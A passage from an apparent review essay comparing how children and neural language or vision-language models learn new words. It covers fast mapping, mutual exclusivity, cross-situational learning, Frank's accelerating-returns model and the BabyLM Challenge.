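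Lampinen and colleagues put the new facts in a model's prompt and had it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that followed from several facts together. They then fine-tuned the model on this text as well as on the original sentences. Fine-tuning then matched in-context learning, and in many cases did better. The prompt acts like the hippocampus in complementary learning systems theory, since it holds the fact while the model writes the training text. The weights still learn from many examples, but a person has to supply each fact only once.

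## Models that must match a new word to an object

In most of the experiments on children, the child had to find an object, such as an olive tray, a plastic gadget or the koba. A model that learns only from text can define an invented word and use it in new sentences, but it cannot pick out the thing the word names. Children's fast mapping is mostly about this link between word and thing, which linguists and philosophers call reference. The closest machine counterparts are therefore models that receive pictures, speech or video along with the words.

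### From a picture to a word vector

Lazaridou and colleagues built such a model in 2014, in their wampimuk study, and named one of its tests "fast mapping" after the research on children. They made word vectors from 2.7 billion words of text, and picture vectors by counting small visual features in 100,000 web images that players of an online game had tagged. Using concepts that had both kinds of vector, they trained a neural network to turn a picture vector into the matching word vector. Given pictures of an unfamiliar animal, the network predicts where the animal's word vector should lie and picks the word with the nearest vector.

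The fast mapping test used 34 concrete things, such as a gorilla, a clarinet and a dishwasher. The researchers built each word vector from only a few random sentences, to imitate a learner who has had little exposure to the names. The network ranked the 34 words for each thing's pictures. In a second version, it ranked the 34 things' pictures for each word. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, which would be about 17 by guessing.

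| Sentences per word | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From picture to word | 12.6 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| From word to picture | 14.5 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 12.2 | 5.9 |

After one sentence, the network could name pictures better than chance, but it could hardly find the picture that goes with a word, which is the task children usually face. The average rank of 14.5 is weak evidence that the network learned anything, because an average of 34 random ranks varies by about 1.7. Lazaridou and colleagues argue that going from picture to word is more natural, because a learner often notices an odd object first and then listens for its name.

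The test also only partly matches learning from a single exposure, because the word vector came from one sentence but the picture vector combined every image with the right tag, and tags in this collection covered 70 images on average. Some of the errors came from the pictures. Images of cookers tend to show whole kitchens, and the network's top guess for one was "potato".

### What text alone teaches about names

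Children usually find the right object by mutual exclusivity. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether a model could acquire this habit from child-directed speech without visual input, training 45 small language models on about four million words. The models had three sizes, from 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, and three training lengths, with five models for each combination.

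The main test measured the probability a model gave to the next word. One version of an item starts with "there is a cup and a book" and ends with "this is a" and a gap. The other version adds "that is a cup" in between. If a model has learned that different things have different names, the added sentence should make "cup" less likely in the gap, since the cup has already been named and "this" is presumably the other object. Instead, the added sentence made "cup" more likely in 85% of the items in one setting and in at least 98% in the other eight. On average, the word became 1.8 to 4.4 times as likely.

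The likely cause is that adults repeat nouns when they talk to young children. They name a ball, ask the child whether she sees the ball, and then tell her to get the ball. Nine common nouns in this corpus had, on average, a 36% chance of reappearing within the next three sentences. Only 524 of the nearly 894,000 sentences contained two of these nouns, and most of those were compounds like "kitty cat". A model trained on this text is therefore likely to learn to predict repetition, and it rarely sees one name contrasted with another.

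Cacioli also found that tests with invented words can make a model appear to have the bias when it does not. The full item mentions a familiar thing and a new one ("there is a cup and a dax"), then continues with "the toma is the" and a gap. A model gets a point if it assigns the invented word a higher probability there than "cup". The models averaged 2.7 points out of 8. When Cacioli removed the familiar thing from the first sentence, leaving "there is a dax", the average rose to 6.0. Mutual exclusivity cannot explain that score, because there was no longer a cup to rule out. Mentioning one invented word had made the others more likely, probably because their vectors lie close together.

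The better a model was at predicting text, the less it repeated the noun, but the effect never disappeared. The models were tiny by current standards (Llama-3 8B has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest), and Cacioli does not rule out that much larger ones would behave differently. The main test also measures what children do only indirectly, since both of its objects are familiar.

### When models develop mutual exclusivity

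Cacioli concludes that mutual exclusivity may require referents, the things that words stand for. But referents are not sufficient, because Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, found the opposite bias in networks that had them. Cacioli nevertheless cites their work as a success.

Gandhi and Lake paired 100 words with 100 objects, representing each word only by its own input unit and each object only by its own output unit. They trained more than 400 networks of different designs on 90 of the pairs and then presented the other ten words. A learner who had noticed that every object has exactly one name would put all the probability on the ten unused objects. A network that spreads its probability evenly would put 10% on them. Almost all the trained networks put close to none on them.

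This follows from ordinary training. The probabilities of all the objects must add up to 1, and an unused object is never the right answer, so training pushes the probabilities of unused objects toward zero. The network in effect learns that these objects never have names. Networks that classify photographs have the same problem. Gandhi and Lake simulated a learner going through the ImageNet collection once, with some categories appearing far more often than others. The chance that the next image belonged to a new category stayed above 5% until the learner had seen about 112,000 images. A real classifier's estimate of that chance fell below 5% after about 9,000.

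Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020), in *Deep daxes*, showed two ways to produce the bias. Their networks learn a vector for each word and each object. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of wrong pairs apart, and the choice of wrong pairs matters. Suppose a parent says "book" when a book is in view. Competition among objects pushes the word "book" away from a cat. Competition among words pushes the book away from the word "kitty", so a network can learn that an object with one name is unlikely to have another.

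The second way is to change how the network chooses. It can pick the object most similar to the word, or it can pick the object o with the highest

P(word | o)

which is the probability that a speaker would use this word for that object. Suppose, with invented and simplified numbers, that "dax" scores 3 with a book and 3 with an unfamiliar gadget. On similarity alone, they tie. But the word "book" scores 9 with the book and 1 with the gadget. So "dax" gets 3/12 = 0.25 of the book's total and 3/4 = 0.75 of the gadget's, and the network picks the gadget. This is a calculation of the pragmatic account of children's choices, in which a speaker who wanted the book would have said "book".

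Gulordava and colleagues tested both methods on 620 utterances to children, annotated with the objects in view, and on about 30,000 captioned photographs. In the photographs, dogs served as the new object because training never paired them with their names. The table shows how often the networks chose the new object.

| Competition during training | Child speech, by similarity | Child speech, by P(word \| o) | Photographs, by similarity | Photographs, by P(word \| o) |
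|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among objects | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Among words | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

A network performed at chance if it had neither competition among words nor the second way of choosing. With photographs, competition among words was not enough, because the network also had to learn to tell the objects apart. However, the new items were not entirely new to these networks, because training had included those items as examples of wrong answers.

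A weaker form of the bias can appear without such preparation. Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, trained a network on recordings of 13 spoken words and photographs of the objects they name. They then played it a new word, such as "guitar", and showed it a picture of the new object and one of a familiar object, such as an elephant. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network chose the new object 56% to 60% of the time, depending on how much its vision and audio components had been trained beforehand, and 64% of the time with a different training objective.

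The researchers checked several other explanations. With two new objects, the network chose at random. When they played "ball" and showed it a guitar and an elephant, it still preferred the guitar. When they played "elephant", it usually chose the elephant, so it was not simply choosing whatever was new. They traced the bias to training, which gathers the vectors for each familiar word and its pictures into a tight group and spreads these groups far apart. The vectors for new words and new pictures fall between the groups, closer to each other than to anything familiar.

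The arrangement can also mislead the network. When it heard "bus" and had to choose between a bus and a boat, it picked the boat 91% of the time, apparently because the two words begin with the same sound.

In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025) improved the network until it recognized familiar words almost perfectly. Its preference for new objects rose to between 66% and 68% in English, French and Dutch. Bilingual children often rely on mutual exclusivity less than monolingual children do, perhaps because they know that a thing can have two names. Networks trained on two languages also showed a weaker bias in five of six comparisons, but several differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

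Larger models do not necessarily have a stronger bias. Vision-language models are large neural networks that take both images and text as input. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, showed several of them computer-generated rooms containing toys and an invented object, and asked "Where is the dax?" The model had to mark the object's position. The researchers counted only the cases in which the model had found all the familiar objects, and calculated

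score = (share of new objects chosen − share of familiar objects chosen) / (sum of the two shares)

A model would score 1 if it always chose the new object and −1 if it always chose a familiar one. With one toy in the room, the best of six models scored 0.47 and three scored below zero. With a second toy, the best score fell to 0.05 and the other five models scored below zero. Two-year-olds still chose well among four familiar objects and a new one, although they took longer.

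Some of the models' difficulty may come from the task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no position for the new object almost 90% of the time. All the models did better when the prompt listed the objects by name, including the dax, but that list is also a clue that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### One pairing or many

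These tests measure only the choice a model makes in the moment. To find out what a network stores, Vong and Lake (2022), in *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks*, first trained two networks on the trials that Yu and Smith gave adults in a 2007 experiment. On each trial, the adults saw two, three or four unusual objects and heard as many nonce words. Nobody told them which word went with which object, so they had to notice which ones kept appearing together, which psychologists call cross-situational learning. After meeting each of the 18 words six times, the adults knew on average 16 of them when two appeared at once, 13 when three did and 10 when four did. The networks did about as well after going through the same trials once.

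Vong and Lake then showed each network a new object with its name and nothing else in view. A single pairing in the middle or at the end of training was enough for the network to choose the right object later. When the pairing came at the very start, the network did no better than chance. Later trials may have overwritten the new word, or the network may have had nothing to compare it with yet. The result resembles the finding that children need to know at least one color word before they can easily learn another.

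The test was fairly easy, though, because the only wrong answer was always a familiar object, which a child can rule out without remembering the new word. Whether these networks could do so is unclear. After one lesson that showed a new object beside a familiar one, the first network chose the new object 75% of the time and the second performed at chance, and neither did well consistently when Vong and Lake varied the training settings. Vong and Lake also describe a 2020 study by Hill and colleagues in which an agent in a simulated room heard a new object's name and then had to pick up that object from among others. It did this reliably only after extensive practice at similar tasks, much like the models trained with Minnow.

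The networks in the 2022 study learned from tidy pictures of single objects. In 2024, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake published a model in *Science* that had learned from what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera for about 200 hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months, according to *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025). The researchers used 61 hours of the video, pairing its frames with transcripts of speech to the child.

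Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, explain how the model learns. One network turns a video frame into a vector v, and another turns an utterance into a vector u by averaging the vectors of its words. Training then raises the probability of matching each utterance to its own frame instead of to others:

P(frame | utterance) = exp(u · v / τ) / (sum of exp(u · v′ / τ) over a set of frames)

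Here v′ stands for each frame in the set, and τ is a constant, 0.07 in the 2025 models. Suppose the right frame has a similarity of 0.30 to the utterance and two others have 0.10 and 0.05. The three exponentials are about 72.7, 4.2 and 2.0, so the right frame gets a probability of 0.92. A single utterance such as "look at the ball" doesn't reveal which word goes with which part of the scene. But training moves the vector for "ball" a little toward every frame in which somebody says the word, and over many frames, a ball is what those frames have most in common.

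In the test, the model received one word and four frames and had to pick the frame that matched the word. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 common categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on a very large set of captioned pictures, scored 66.7%, so the frames themselves were probably part of the difficulty. The 2024 model performed only modestly on 64 categories pictured outside the child's surroundings.

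Because one child's recordings might have been unusually helpful, Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to cover about 500 hours of video from three children and trained separate models on each. On 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The child whose model scored lowest often heard her parents talk about things unrelated to what was in view. For the original child, training on about 3.5 times as much data raised the score on the earlier test only slightly, to 63.2%.

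These results support the idea that a child's surroundings contain enough information to link many common words to things, but they provide little evidence about fast mapping. The 2025 models left out any word that occurred only once or twice in the transcripts, so a word like "chromium", which a teacher uses once, would not have entered the vocabulary. The models were trained on up to 100 passes through their data, and the test words were among the most common in the children's homes.

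Other researchers have reduced the repetition. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that went through the recordings once, in the order the child experienced them, and still learned to link words with objects. This answers an objection by Bowers, who argued in 2025 that models trained so differently from children cannot tell us about children's learning. But each word still occurred in many scenes. *Objects Before Words* (2026) points out that the 2024 model trained on a single frame per utterance, in which the object mentioned might be hidden or out of view. Following objects through neighboring frames improved the results, but only modestly outside the child's own video.

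### How far a new name extends

A learner who has linked a name to one object must still decide what else the name applies to. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür and colleagues compared how people and vision-language models do this after one example. They gave invented names to 90 things. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich", thirty were blends, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and thirty resembled nothing that exists. They altered each picture in up to 20 small steps, for example by removing parts, bending the shape, or changing the color or background, which produced 19,176 images.

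In one experiment, a model was given the original picture with its new name, along with four other captioned pictures, and asked to name an altered version of the original. The models used the invented name least often for familiar objects. GPT-4o Mini often gave the ordinary name instead, and usually called a chair a chair. This resembles mutual exclusivity, but the models may just have had trouble replacing the ordinary name with a new one.

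In another experiment, 30 people and five models saw an original beside its altered version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same invented name. The people gave 2,400 ratings in total. People and models largely agreed on which changes mattered. Adding or removing parts and bending the shape lowered the ratings far more than changing the color or background did. However, the models' ratings fell much more slowly. After ten steps of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they disagreed that the name still applied, while most of the models were still between 4 and 6.

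People were also stricter about things that resembled nothing real. By the last step, they rated these about two points lower than familiar things, while the models rated both kinds about the same. Tür and colleagues suggest that people expect a familiar kind of thing to keep its identity when its appearance changes. A dog missing a leg is still a dog, but nobody knows which parts of an invented object make it what it is. The models' ratings seem to depend mainly on how similar the two pictures look.

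The models may accept shared names so readily partly because they tend to agree with the question. To check this, Tür and colleagues gave one of them, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of pictures showing two entirely different things. It most often answered 3, but for 30% of the pairs it answered 6, meaning that both could have the same name. Most of these mistakes occurred when the second picture showed one of the invented objects.

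## How many exposures children and language models need

A child usually hears a word many times before she says it. Her parents say "ball" in the garden, at bath time and while looking for one under the sofa, each time with several other things in view. Researchers disagree about how a learner uses these scenes, and therefore about how much each further exposure helps.

### Collecting evidence or keeping one guess

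One view is that learners combine evidence from all the scenes in which they hear a word. If they hear it first with a ball and a bat in view, and later with a ball and a dog, only the ball was there both times. Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, showed that adults can learn this way, and Vong and Lake later repeated the experiment with neural networks. Each lesson took the 38 students less than six minutes, and many said before the test that they were sure they knew none of the words.

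In a second experiment, 28 students saw four objects and heard four words on every trial. They learned about 5 of 9 words after eight exposures to each, and 5.5 after twelve. With 18 words to learn, they learned 9.5 after six exposures to each. Yu and Smith attribute this to the larger set, in which a word is less likely to keep appearing with the same wrong object.

Babies can do a simple version of this task. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested 28 infants of about 12 months and 27 of about 14 months. The infants saw 30 slides, each with two colored shapes, while a voice said two nonce words. Each of the six words occurred with its shape ten times, and the lesson took less than four minutes. When the infants then heard one word at a time and saw two shapes, they looked longer at the correct one, reliably for four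 of the six words. The test followed immediately, so it does not show whether they would have remembered the words the next day.

Real scenes are much harder to interpret than two shapes on a white screen. Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, used 40-second videos of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months. They muted the videos, added a beep where the parent had said a particular word, and asked 37 adults to guess the word. The 288 clips covered the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the parents used most. In 90% of the clips, fewer than a third of the viewers guessed correctly. At least half guessed correctly in only 7% of the clips, all of them for nouns.

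If those figures hold for children, a learner hears a word in an informative scene about one time in 14. For names of ordinary objects, such as "bag" and "horse", it would be about one time in six. These estimates apply to a complete beginner, because Medina and colleagues removed the speech to imitate someone who knows none of the other words.

In a second experiment, 64 adults saw five clips for each mystery word, mixed in with clips for other words, and guessed after each one. A nonce word now replaced the beep, so they could tell which clips belonged together. For most groups, only one of the five clips was informative. When it came first, 66% of the guesses made after it were correct, as were 37% of the final answers. When it came third or fifth, only about 10% of the final answers were correct. A learner who kept a tally of everything in view should have reached the same answer regardless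 of the order.

Medina and colleagues concluded that a learner makes a single guess at a word's meaning, forgets the alternatives, and checks the guess against the next scene. A wrong guess also makes the right meaning harder to learn for a while. When the informative clip came last, 22% of people guessed correctly on seeing it, compared with 47% of those who had taken a break of one to three days just before it.

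One objection to video studies is that viewers may not notice what the child in the video is attending to. *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) discusses this objection and avoids it by using pictures on a plain screen. Fifteen students heard a made-up word, clicked on one of five pictures, and then heard the word four more times with different sets of pictures. After clicking on the right object for a word, they were right nearly half the time when they next heard it. After a wrong click, they were right 20% of the time, which is chance, even though the right object had been on the screen both times. Another 29 students also performed at chance after a wrong click, even when the earlier screen had shown only two pictures.

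A group can appear to learn a word gradually even if each person keeps only one guess at a time. Suppose every screen has two pictures, nobody forgets a guess, and a wrong object never appears with the same word again. Half the people guess correctly on the first screen and keep their guess. On the second screen, the rest find that their object is gone and guess again. Half of them are now right, which makes 75% overall. By the fifth screen, 97% are right. The average rises smoothly, although each person goes from wrong to right in one step. In Trueswell and colleagues' last experiment, the students who saw two pictures every time improved from 50% to 90% correct.

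Later experiments showed that people remember more than their current guess about a word's meaning. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *What have we learned from 15 years of research on cross-situational word learning?*, describe one in which adults who failed to learn some words in a first session learned them more easily than new words in a second. In another, people clicked on the right object but also glanced at wrong ones that had often appeared with the word. Roembke and colleagues favor a mixed account, in which associations build up gradually and explicit guesses influence which ones grow. Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, had already tried to combine the two views. The evidence for young children is less clear. Some studies suggest that they keep only one guess per word, and few have tested whether children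 retain what they learn.

On either account, some exposures help far more than others, so the number of times a child has heard a word is only a rough measure of her chances to learn it. But it still helps predict when she will learn it. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) compared the ages at which children learn 225 Spanish nouns with how often each noun occurred in recorded speech to seven children. Children learned frequent nouns earlier (a correlation of −0.59), and frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age. Adding each noun's predictability, as measured by three language models, never explained more than another 1.1%.

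### Children learn more from each exposure as they grow

If every exposure counted equally, a two-year-old would learn no more from hearing a word than a one-year-old would. Frank (2026) tested this idea in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using vocabulary checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists from different ages, because a single one cannot show how fast a child's learning is changing.

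Frank started from an accumulator model. Each word is a bucket, each time the child hears it a drop falls in, and she knows the word when the bucket is full. In his version, the chance that a child says a word depends on the difference between her ability, θ, and the word's difficulty, δ:

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Her ability grows with age according to

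θ(t) = ξ + κ × log(t/a₀) + log H

Here t is her age in months, a₀ is a reference age of 18 months, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank set at 365. ξ describes how efficiently she learns, and κ describes how her learning changes with age. The logarithms are natural.

If κ is 1, e^θ grows in proportion to her age. If people also talk to her at a steady rate, it grows in proportion to the amount of speech she has heard, so every drop is the same size. If κ is above 1, her ability grows faster than the total she has heard, so later drops are bigger.

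Between 18 and 24 months, log(t/a₀) rises from 0 to log(24/18) = 0.288, so θ rises by 0.288κ. The next table shows the effect on a word that a child has a 10% chance of saying at 18 months, for κ = 1 and for the lowest and highest values of κ that Frank found for children. The odds are the chance that she says the word divided by the chance that she does not.

| κ | Rise in θ | Odds multiplied by | Chance at 24 months |
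|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 10.6 | 3.05 | 21 | 70% |
| 13.3 | 3.83 | 46 | 84% |

Frank's estimates of κ were 10.6, 11.5 and 12.9 for the three English datasets, 11.6 for Japanese and 13.3 for Norwegian. The fitted model gave 99.5% of children a κ above 1. With κ fixed at 1, the model fitted far worse and predicted that children would not learn some of the words on the checklists until the age of 21. Frank also used the early checklists of 371 Norwegian children to predict each child's next one. With five earlier checklists, allowing κ to be above 1 improved the prediction for 92% of the children.

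Frank's evidence for this comes from how quickly children start to say individual words as they get older. The sudden growth in vocabulary that many parents notice in the second year would not have been enough. A child's word count can shoot up even if every exposure adds the same amount of learning, because the child may have heard many words often enough to learn them at about the same time.

### The same measurement on language models

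Frank then trained GPT-2 models, which have 124 million parameters, on up to 24 million words from the CHILDES archive, roughly the amount of speech a three-year-old has heard. To track word learning, he measured how improbable each of 609 checklist words was under the model where it occurred in text outside the training data. Words become less improbable as training goes on, and the steepness of this change corresponds to κ.

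He estimated κ both by following single models through training and by training 180 separate models on amounts of text ranging from half a million words to the full 24 million. Both methods gave values around 1. To check that the difference between models and children did not come from the estimation method, he fitted the same kind of curve to the children's records, and the typical value was between 6 and 10. He also reanalyzed published results for a GPT-2 model and three networks of other designs, all trained on ordinary text instead of speech to children, and again found values near 1.

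The models' overall improvement followed a power law. Frank calculated that the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to D^(−0.32), where D is the number of words in the training data. Doubling the data removes about 20% of that error, whether from one million words to two million or from 12 million to 24 million. The equivalent percentage for children rose with age.

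κ probably does not literally measure the size of a drop. With a κ of 10.6, e^θ would grow more than 100,000-fold between a child's first and third birthdays, while the total speech she has heard would only triple. The checklists may explain part of the high estimate. If a child starts saying a word once her knowledge of it passes some threshold, the record changes abruptly from no to yes even if her knowledge grew steadily, which raises the estimate of κ. The measure for GPT-2 is graded and has no such threshold. Frank notes that estimates of κ are not directly comparable across versions of his model that treat words differently, but they stayed far above 1 in every version he tried.

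A second result depends less on the exact value of κ. Frank estimated how many times a child has heard each word by the age at which half of children say it. This number fell steeply with age for nouns, verbs and function words. By his estimate, a child hears about 561,000 words a month. A word that makes up one in 10,000 of them, and that children first say at 18 months, would have occurred about 1,000 times by then. A word ten times rarer that they first say at 30 months would have occurred about 170 times. The checklists may exaggerate this decline, because they consist of words that toddlers commonly say and so would omit a rare word that took thousands of exposures to learn.

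### Fast mapping as the skill of a practiced learner

Frank gives the example of a toddler who may have heard "book" thousands of times before she says it. A few years later she hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day. If his account is right, fast mapping is largely a skill of practiced learners, and much of their practice comes from learning earlier words slowly.

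The experiments with children are mostly consistent with this. Three-year-olds generally remembered new object names better than two-year-olds did, and children seem to need a first color word before they can learn another quickly. However, Frank's data stop at 36 months, so they don't cover the ibex example.

Children also don't need thousands of exposures to form a first link. Smith and Yu's one-year-olds linked words to shapes after ten exposures, each ambiguous by itself. But they only had to look at the right shape a few minutes later, whereas a child in Frank's records had to say the word at home, often enough for a parent to notice. The thousands of exposures to "book" are therefore a better measure of extended mapping than of fast mapping.

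Frank suggests two kinds of cause for the acceleration. One is that children's brains mature. Over the first three years their memory improves and they recognize words faster, so they can learn more from each sentence. The other is that they learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out what new words mean.

Researchers disagree about how much earlier learning can explain faster word learning later. Smith and Yu proposed that many partly learned associations in infancy could support later learning from a single exposure. They cite a simulation by Yu in which a network of partly learned links sped up the learning of all the words in it. But in 2009 Mitchell and McMurray modified an accumulator model so that words learned early made later ones easier to learn. This changed the shape and timing of vocabulary growth, but it could not produce acceleration unless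 the differences in difficulty among the words already did.

Frank thinks changes in the amount or order of speech are unlikely to be the cause. Parents do not usually adjust their language closely to the child's level, and in four sets of recordings the amount of speech per hour did not change significantly with age. He leaves open whether richer conversation helps.

A language model's network does not mature as a brain does, and Frank doubts that ordinary training gives it anything like a child's growing ability to make inferences. This may be a limit of ordinary training rather than of networks in general, because small models that Wang and colleagues trained with Minnow on some words could then learn new ones from a few sentences. Frank measured only what GPT-2 stored in its weights, so his results do not show how well a model uses a new word in its prompt.

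He acknowledges other limits to his study. It compares how well statistical models fit existing records, and nobody has tested whether changing a child's experience changes the acceleration. Checklists depend on parents' memory and on how much a child talks, so a quiet child who understands many words gets a low score. Frank would like the model tested against direct measures of vocabulary.

### The data gap

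Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. Frank estimates that a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. Developers routinely train language models on trillions of words, and one trillion is 25,000 times the top of that range.

These totals do not measure how much text a model needs to learn the language of a three-year-old, because large models also learn many languages, programming and much of what people have written about science. A fairer comparison would train a model on about as much language as a child gets and test what it learns.

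Researchers have been doing this since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes the two main divisions, which limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. At Frank's average rate, a child hears 10 million words in about a year and a half and 100 million in about 15 years, so only the smaller division matches what a toddler hears.

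Participants may train their models on the text ten times, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains, and may use any amount of computation. A child hears each sentence once, although parents repeat themselves and she may remember what they said.

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the most consistent gains in the first round came from changing the network's design or training objective, preparing the text carefully and searching for better settings. Many participants tried curriculum learning, in which the model gets easier text first, but only one such method led to a significant improvement. This agrees with Frank's view that the order of the input does not explain children's acceleration. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) again reported that changes to the design and the objective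 worked better than a curriculum.

Adding images has not closed the gap between models and children either. In the second round, the organizers supplied images with text, but *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that learning from both remained difficult. Children learn words together with the things they see, so the difficulty probably came more from how the models combined images with text than from a lack of useful information in the images.

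The 2026 round is the fourth, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes its tracks as the two English tracks and a new multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese. It also points out that the task does not require simulating a child completely. The task is useful for studying language learning because researchers control everything the model processes and can keep copies of the model at every stage of training.

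So far we have learned more from the challenge about grammar than about words. One of its main tests uses pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Models trained on 100 million words or fewer can do well on this test, so learning much of English grammar does not require trillions of words. Other tests cover general knowledge or how well a model keeps track of things described in a text, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* notes that several of them seem noisy.

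*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an official test for 2026 that tracks the probability a model gives each word during training and compares the resulting learning curves with records of when children learn the words. A good score would show that a model and children find the same words easy, but this could be only because those words are frequent. Portillo López's results suggest that this is a real possibility, since the predictability of Spanish nouns barely helped him predict when children learn them once he knew how often children heard them. The test also does not show whether a model needs fewer exposures for later words, the difference Frank found between GPT-2 and children.

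## Does a need for large corpora make a model implausible as a learner?

A three-year-old has heard tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. It is tempting to conclude that children must learn words in some other way, but this conclusion depends on an argument with several steps:

1. People learn a word's meaning from one exposure.
2. Distributional models cannot do this.
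3. A model of human word learning must match human efficiency.
4. Therefore, distributional models are not plausible accounts of human word learning.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and "learn" has the same sense throughout. Herbelot and Baroni started from a similar position. They thought that fast mapping should be a "prerequisite" for any system claimed to be cognitively plausible, because an intelligent agent should be able to make educated guesses about new concepts. But they built Nonce2Vec to show that a distributional model could learn from one sentence.

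### What people learn from one exposure

"Learning a word's meaning" can refer to very different achievements. Two-year-olds who pick the right object for "the cheem" may forget the word within minutes, and most of the three-year-olds who learned something from hearing "chromium" once knew only that it named a color. So people learn something from one exposure, but hardly ever the whole meaning.

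A critic can fairly reply that a partial meaning is enough for the argument. Adults who had read one sentence about a "prese" could usually tell that nobody sips one, and the four-year-olds in Waxman and Booth's study still found the koba a week after a short lesson. But the same standard then has to apply to the model. The definition test was far stricter than these tests, because it compared Nonce2Vec's guess from one sentence with a vector learned from all of Wikipedia.

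The critic may find a better example in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, where Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy describe how people also learn from one sentence about words they already know. A child who hears at school that sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals may change her idea of dolphins permanently. An adult who hears "I left the car on the street" knows where to look for the car. Neither has to remember an unfamiliar sound, which seems to be a large part of the difficulty for toddlers. Holland's experiments showed that young children forget many facts they hear once, so the ability is clearest in older learners.

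### Adding a word and acquiring a vocabulary

Distributional models can learn a word from one exposure, but only if they start with a vocabulary. Adding up the vectors of the surrounding words gives a passable first guess at the new word's meaning, and large language models can use a word that has appeared only in their prompt.

The premise is closer to the truth about what a model stores. Lake and Murphy give the example of a model trained to predict the missing word in "Sharks are fish but dolphins are ___." If the model gives "fish" a high probability, training slightly adjusts the vectors for several words and many other weights in the network, so that "mammals" becomes a little more likely next time. The model needs to process the sentence many times before it reliably produces the right answer, and even then it may not apply the fact to sentences worded differently.

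Lake and Murphy used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as an example of a model that people can't correct just by telling it something, as they could a person. It wrote a story about a newly discovered herd of "four-horned, silver-white unicorns". Lake and Murphy doubted that telling it that unicorns have one horn would help, since one sentence among millions of web pages has a trivial effect.

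One can also correct a current model in the prompt, but the model loses the correction when the prompt ends, just as it loses a new word. The objection therefore still applies to long-term storage, where two-year-olds also did badly.

A model that starts with no vocabulary needs a lot of language to learn words, but so do people. Frank estimates that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it. Nobody learns a first vocabulary from one exposure per word, so the only difference to explain is how much language each learner needs in total.

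### Two ways of counting exposures

A three-year-old and Nonce2Vec can come out equal or differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on what one counts.

If we count only exposures to the new word, the child and the model each had one. The teacher in the chromium experiment asked for the tray on one occasion, and Nonce2Vec processed one definition once. The child had a slight advantage, because the teacher said "chromium" twice.

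Counting all earlier language input gives a different result. Frank takes 24 million words as roughly what a three-year-old has heard, with 30 to 40 million as an upper bound. Herbelot and Baroni trained their background space on five passes through 1.6 billion words.

| | Three-year-old | Nonce2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions on which the learner met the new word | 1 | 1 |
| Words of earlier language | About 24 million | 1.6 billion |
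| Times through that language | 1 | 5 |
| Total words processed | About 24 million | 8 billion |
| Waking hours of seeing, hearing and touching things | About 13,000 | 0 |

The model had about 67 times as much text as the child had heard, or 333 times as much counting each training pass separately. If the child had heard 40 million words, the upper bound, the ratios are 40 and 200. At the average rate Frank estimates, 561,000 words a month, a child would need about 238 years to hear 1.6 billion words.

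The model's vocabulary was also much larger than a child's. Its background space contained every word that occurred at least 50 times in the corpus, including words that occurred as rarely as once in every 32 million. If those words were equally rare in speech to children, a three-year-old would probably never have heard a given one of them.

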